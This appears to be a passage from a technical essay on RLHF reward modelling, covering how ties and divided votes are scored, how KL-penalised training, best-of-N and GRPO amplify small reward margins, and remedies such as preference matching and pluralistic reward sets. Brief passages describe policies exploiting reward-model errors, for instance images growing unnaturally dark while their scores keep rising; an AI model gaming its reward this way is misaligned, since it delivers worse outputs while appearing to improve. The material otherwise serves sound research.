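Both are lowest when q equals p. When the vote is evenly split, a prediction of 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25 and a prediction of 90 percent has a score of 0.41, so an evaluator now scores worse if it arbitrarily prefers one of two greetings.

Cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose the vote is 75–25, one model predicts 51 percent and another predicts 99. Both pick the right winner, and both get a Brier score of 0.245 because they are off by 24 percentage points. Their cross-entropies are 0.68 and 1.16, against a best possible value of 0.56. Cross-entropy is the better guide for RLHF here, because the ideal reward margin is 1.10 and the models' margins are 0.04 and 4.60. The overconfident model is much further from the ideal and would push the policy much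 harder.

Neither measure reaches zero unless the votes are unanimous, because some of the error comes from the voters. With few votes per pair, the size of that part is unknown. Developers can still compare two models on the same votes, because the voters' part of the error is the same for both. With enough pairs, one vote per pair is sufficient. Developers should first rescale each model's rewards by the single factor that minimizes cross-entropy on separate data. Otherwise, the comparison would penalize a model for an error of scale that changing β would correct.

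A reward model can predict the vote share on every pair correctly and still fail to distinguish indifferent raters from divided ones. The greetings, the immigration question and the toasts all split the vote evenly, so a margin of zero gets the best possible Brier score and cross-entropy on each.

Votes that include ties provide more information. Suppose everyone calls the greetings a tie, while the immigration question gets 47.7 percent for each side and 4.6 percent ties, as in the earlier example. A Davidson model with ν = 1 and a margin of zero predicts 25, 50 and 25 percent for both pairs. On the immigration question, its cross-entropy over the three outcomes is 1.35, compared with a best possible value of 0.85. The two-way vote could not show this error. The test set would also need repeat judgements to separate lasting division from noise.

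## How strongly does training push on a contested output under each model?

Suppose a large panel compares two responses, A and B. Thirty percent prefer A, 20 percent prefer B and 50 percent call it a tie. A is slightly ahead, but half the panel sees no difference worth reporting, so there is little reason to push the policy hard towards A. How hard training pushes towards A depends on what the developers do with the ties.

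| Treatment of the votes | Calculation | Reward margin | Change in the odds of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties split | log(55/45) | 0.20 | × 7 |
| Rao-Kupper | ½ · [log(30/70) − log(20/80)] | 0.27 | × 15 |
| Davidson | log(30/20) | 0.41 | × 58 |
| Ties dropped | log(30/20) | 0.41 | × 58 |
| One majority label | No best fit | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The Rao-Kupper line uses the two win rates. A's log odds of winning are d − α and B's are −d − α, so half the difference is d. If the reference policy produced A and B equally often, the optimal policy would choose A over B 88, 94 or 98 percent of the time.

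Both tie models reproduce these votes exactly because the table, for illustration, uses values of ν fitted to this one pair (3.06 for Rao-Kupper and 1.02 for Davidson). Developers would use one ν for a whole dataset, and neither model would then match every pair.

The last row is the standard format. If developers record only that A beat B, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin fits best. In practice, similar pairs with the opposite label limit the margin, but not always by much. Zhang and colleagues found that after training on majority votes, the average prediction on tied pairs was 66 percent, which would multiply the odds by about 760 when β is 0.1. After training on every vote, the average was 58 percent, which corresponds to a factor of 25.

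### Most of the difference disappears when β changes

Retuning β cancels any uniform rescaling of the margins, so the push on a near-tied pair matters only relative to the push on other pairs. The stronger push under Davidson's model in the first table therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is riskier than splitting the ties.

On a second pair, 90 percent prefer one response, 9 percent call a tie and 1 percent prefer the other. We keep each ν as before and adjust β for each treatment so that training pushes as hard on this clear pair as it does when ties are split at β = 0.1.

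| Treatment | Margin, near-tied pair | Margin, clear pair | Adjusted β | Change in the odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties split | 0.20 | 2.84 | 0.10 | × 7.4 |
| Davidson | 0.41 | 5.72 | 0.20 | × 7.5 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.27 | 3.32 | 0.12 | × 10 |
| Ties dropped | 0.41 | 4.50 | 0.16 | × 13 |

The strongest push is now less than twice the weakest, down from eight times. Davidson's model and splitting ties now give nearly the same push, because splitting ties halves every Davidson margin when ν is 1. Dropping ties pushes hardest on the near-tied pair because it discards half of the judgements on that pair and only 9 percent on the clear pair. The majority label gives both pairs the same target, and no value of β corrects this.

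### Modelling variance can raise the pressure

A model with unequal dispersions might seem bound to treat contested outputs more gently. Case III can do the opposite. Suppose A has a dispersion of 2, B has a dispersion of 0.5, and A wins 60 percent of forced choices, so z is 0.253. The inferred gap is

d = 0.253 · √(2² + 0.5²) = 0.52

With dispersions of 1 for both responses, the same vote gives a gap of 0.253 · √2, or 0.36. At β = 0.1, this gap raises the odds of A by a factor of about 36, compared with about 186 in the previous case. The same vote implies a larger gap when judgements vary more, so the policy moves further towards the response that people disagree about more.

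The dispersion reduces the pressure only if developers also use it when they score responses. At the 25th percentile, a response's score is r − 0.67s. With B's mean set at zero, A scores −0.83 and B scores −0.34, so B is ahead by 0.49 and training multiplies the odds of B over A by about 134. The order flips at about the 36th percentile. The votes and the fitted model are the same whether developers score by the mean or by a low percentile. Preference data therefore can't settle that choice, although it determines which response the policy learns to give.

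### A margin of zero keeps the old lean

Setting the margin of a contested pair to zero preserves the reference policy's lean, so it is not neutral either. A policy that argues for more immigration in 80 percent of its answers would keep doing so, even though the judges split evenly.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, measured how strongly reference policies favor one response over another. They sampled two responses to each prompt and divided the policy's probability of the first by the sum of its probabilities for both. The result was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more moderate. They suspect that length is responsible, because each extra word multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. A large difference in probability between two texts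 therefore need not mean that the policy strongly favors one view, since a view that can be worded in many ways spreads its probability over many texts. To find how a policy leans on immigration, developers would have to sample many answers and count the positions they take.

### Optimisers that ignore the size of the margin

All these figures come from the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem. Some popular methods optimise a different objective, under which a small margin can have as much effect as a large one.

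Best-of-N selection is the simplest case. Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, equally often. With four samples, selection returns B only when all four are B, so A's odds rise to 15 to 1. With eight samples, they rise to 255 to 1. Every treatment of ties in the first table scores A higher than B, so each has this effect, and even a margin of 0.001 would be enough to produce it. If A and B are equally good, users get less variety without any loss of quality.

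Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, has a similar property for a less obvious reason. It samples a group of responses to a prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest. Four responses with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four responses with rewards of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503.

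Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this leads when a prompt has two possible answers. In a group of two different answers, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, so the size of the difference drops out entirely. These are the final shares of the better answer according to their formulas, with β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often:

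| Reward margin | KL-penalised optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 50.2% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 99.8% |

(GRPO also penalises departures from the reference policy differently, so its groups of two stop at 95 percent even for a large margin.) The jump comes between a margin of zero and any positive margin. A tie-aware loss that reduces a margin from 0.4 to 0.01 therefore makes no difference here, and reward models that return decimals almost never give two responses identical scores.

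The formula for groups of two also covers rewards that vary from one judgement to the next. Suppose a randomly drawn member of the panel compares A with B each time and may call a tie. A wins 30 percent of the comparisons and loses 20 percent, so its lead is 0.1. When the lead equals β, the final share is the square root of the reference share, or 71 percent here. The near-tie now has a moderate effect, because half of the comparisons are ties and produce no push. Averaging the panel into a single score before training would have discarded the information about ties.

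*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO is indifferent to how probability is divided among equally rewarded answers. Without a KL penalty, the more likely of two exactly tied answers can therefore extend its lead. Suppose the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per response, gives one good greeting 60 percent of the time, another 20 percent, and a rude reply the rest. The average push on each good greeting's number is proportional to how often that greeting comes up. The first greeting gets three times the push of the second, so its lead widens as long as the policy still gives rude replies.

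### Evidence that near-ties do harm, and some repairs

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each reward as a true value plus noise. When the true values in a group are close together, most of the standard deviation is noise, and dividing by it gives that noise the same spread as any other group's rewards. Removing the division while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a Bradley-Terry style reward model raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and its creative writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1. In mathematics, where rewards are 0 or 1 and free of noise, the division made little difference.

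The same change did much less for variety. It raised the model's score on NoveltyBench, a test of how many different answers a model gives, from 2.08 to 2.28, but the score had been 5.28 before any of this training. The division can explain only a small part of that loss. Ordinary reward maximisation also favours whichever answer scores highest.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a similar problem in image generation. Reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images, and GRPO magnified the differences. Training on one reward model made the images unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising, and training on another oversaturated the colours. They replaced each image's score with its win rate, which is the share of comparisons it wins when a second model compares every pair of images in the group. This improved the overall score on their benchmark by 5.84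 percentage points.

Win rates help if, as Wang and colleagues argue, comparisons of similar images are more reliable than separate scores. But GRPO can still favour some equally good images over others. If a judge who must name a winner ranks four such images consistently, their win rates are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as before, from −1.34 to 1.34. Letting the judge call ties, each worth half a win, would fix this, because all four images would then have a win rate of one half and an advantage of zero.

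Rewards based on vote shares can be amplified too. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films to Reddit users and tried rewarding each film by the share of repliers who had named it. Suppose that, at a given position, one of eight sampled lists has a film that one replier in 40 named, and the other seven have films that nobody named. The first list's advantage is √7, or 2.65, the same as if all 40 had named the film. One run with this kind of reward became unstable, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. However, a different model trained normally on the same kind of reward with a control on list length, so Li and colleagues regard the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

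Forecasting is a cleaner test because the right degree of confidence is known on average. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) attributes overconfident predictions about random outcomes to the division by the standard deviation. In *AlphaBet* (2026), where language models forecast events, the division made both the Brier score and the log score steadily worse but hardly changed how often the top forecast was right. It would probably have a similar effect on contested pairs, leaving the same response in first place but giving it far too much probability.

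Deleting the division also has risks. *GDPO* (2026) reports training small models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76 percent to zero, because training never improved the format reward. Normalising the two rewards separately gave 81 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts instead keeps the updates at a manageable size and preserves the difference between a near-tied group and a clear one. Li and colleagues found that this worked, though the usual division within each group did better in some runs.

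Training could also ignore small score differences, as a Rao-Kupper judge does. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for software agents by setting an agent's reward to zero when its Bradley-Terry score is close to its group's average. But it standardises the scores first, so it treats scores of 0.500 to 0.503 the same as scores of 0 to 3, and the best and worst responses in both groups can still receive nonzero rewards. To keep near-ties from influencing training, developers would have to apply the threshold to the original differences and skip dividing by the standard deviation for any group that falls entirely within the threshold.

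### Small margins and slow training

There is a reason to want large differences in reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward across the responses that a policy gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two sampled responses. If the reward model barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to give, the objective is almost flat and training has little slope to follow. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

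(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. Accuracy doesn't help, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

In their experiments, a large reward model stood in for human judgement, and the policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but had compressed scores. The policy improved much more slowly with it than with models that ranked only about 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the data, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had compressed on purpose. With longer training, the less accurate models eventually stop helping or make the policy worse,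 as it learns to exploit their errors.

If a tie model shrinks all margins by the same factor, developers can compensate with a smaller β and a higher learning rate. If it shrinks margins mainly on near-tied prompts, training slows mainly where there is little to gain. Smaller margins are a problem only when they stand for differences that people care about, which can happen when careless answers bring the vote close to even.

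Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, instead widen the differences deliberately. Before each GRPO update, their method adjusts the rewards in a group to have the largest possible variance while keeping their order, average and permitted range. This puts nearly all rewards at the top or bottom of the range. If rewards can run from 0 to 1 and the four responses are equally probable, 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 become 1, 1, 0.006 and 0. Yang and colleagues report considerably faster training, but the adjustment discards the evidence that the responses were almost equally good, including anything a tie model had learned about how close they were.

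### Giving each response its share of the vote

Developers who think these pressures are too strong have to say how strong they should be. Xiao and colleagues propose that the policy should reproduce the population's preferences. In their example, a vote between two responses splits 51–49. Maximising the reward alone produces the majority's response every time. With a KL penalty and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the majority's response appears 60 percent of the time when β is 0.1 and 98 percent when β is 0.01. A reference policy that heavily favours the majority's response can also eliminate the minority's, regardless of the reward. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of the minority's response preference collapse.

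Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x)

For each prompt, this objective equals a constant minus the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to e^r, so that distribution is the optimum. Its odds between any two responses equal the odds in the Bradley-Terry vote. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty matches these odds, apart from adding terms that don't affect the optimum. In the 30–20–50 example, the policy would choose A over B 55 percent of the time with ties split and 60 percent with ties dropped, instead of 88 to 98 percent.

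The bonus also rewards variety among meaningless strings of words. With the bonus, a small model, OPT-1.3B, stopped writing readable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its own words are, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses that the reference policy finds sufficiently probable and keep a KL-style penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by about 30 percent when β was 1 and by 13 percent when β was 0.1.

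Reinforcement learning can produce the wrong shares of answers even when the reward targets the right ones. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines a reward that is higher for popular answers and lower when other sampled responses give the same answer. With groups of two, the penalty for repetition applies to both responses or to neither, so subtracting the group mean cancels it, and the remaining signal always favours the more popular answer. According to the paper's formula, a 60–40 target becomes 100–0 with groups of two, 80–20 with groups of four and 73–27 with groups of eight. This distortion occurs even without dividing by the standard deviation.

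The tests used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. GRPO with two samples per question raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. The proposed alternative, which credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

The main objection to matching is that a vote share is not always worth reproducing. If 30 percent of judges choose the worse of two medical answers because they are in a hurry, the policy should not give that answer 30 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues aim to match vote shares only on prompts with no single correct answer, but forced-choice votes on those prompts still mix taste with noise. The method also has the same optimum as inclusive learning, so it has the same bias towards views that people can word in many ways. Xu and colleagues predicted that long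 answers would benefit. The results on Llama-2-7B fit that prediction, since at β = 1 the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens in the version that matched best.

### Penalising uncertainty

Developers who worry more about errors than about minorities can lower the reward of any response whose value is in doubt, as Sun and colleagues do with an overlap penalty and Siththaranjan, Fang and their colleagues do with low-percentile scores.

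These results suggest that uncertain rewards are more often wrong, but a penalty on uncertainty learned from forced choices also lowers the scores of responses that people simply disagree about. In the Case III example, scoring responses by the 25th percentile of their reward makes the policy choose B over A more than 99 percent of the time, although 60 percent of people prefer A. The policy would almost never write the shipping forecast, even for people who like it. The case for a penalty is strongest when a bad answer does far more harm than a good one does good, which isn't true of a retirement toast.

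### Keeping several reward models

With either a penalty or a margin of zero, training still produces one policy for everybody. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) instead train a set of reward models, each with its own policy. They aim for a calibrated set, meaning that for every pair of responses A and B, the share of reward models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who do. They prove that a small set can come close to this, and their trained sets matched annotators' disagreements better. The method doesn't require knowing which annotator gave which answer.

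On the immigration question, half the reward models would score one response 4 points higher, and half would score the other 4 points higher. At β = 0.1, each policy would almost always give the response its own reward model scores higher. Drawing a policy at random for each user would then split the answers 50–50, even if the reference policy had split them 80–20.

Calibration constrains only the shares, which don't show why people disagreed. If the judges of two greetings clicked at random, half the reward models would score one greeting well above the other, and half would do the reverse. That is harmless, but some reward models would also favor the worse medical answer that the hurried 30 percent of judges chose, and some users would get a policy trained on those models. Developers must also decide which users get which policy. Letting users choose works for differences in taste, but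 for political questions it again raises the worry about telling people what they already believe.

### Maximising average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge a method by how well off it leaves users on average. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. In the Schrödinger's cat example, choosing the plain answer instead of the technical one would give a ratio of 6.0 to 1.4, or 4.3.

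Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can recover average values from decisive votes alone. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person votes according to their own Bradley-Terry model. People with weak preferences then vote less consistently, so the noise carries information about preference strength. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A by 1 point and 40 percent prefer B by 6. B is better on average and wins 56 percent of the votes, because the people who prefer A often pick B by chance. But if the majority prefers A by 3 points, A wins 57 percent of the votes although B is still better on average. People with a 3-point preference already vote almost consistently, so a stronger preference barely changes their votes.

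Some distortion is therefore unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority vote, has the lowest worst-case distortion. RLHF and DPO can have about twice that distortion without a KL penalty, and far more or even unlimited distortion with one, depending on which pairs the judges compare. In Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, GRPO with groups of two has the same reward term as Nash learning when the rewards come from people's pairwise choices. In that case GRPO should ignore the size of the reward gap, although doing so is harmful when the rewards are a reward model's scores.

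These guarantees concern the worst case, so they don't show that Nash learning leaves users better off on typical prompts. The more serious objection is that how consistently annotators choose is not a reliable measure of how strongly they prefer an output. A careless annotator with strong preferences can choose as inconsistently as a careful one with weak preferences, so the average would underweight the careless annotator's interests.
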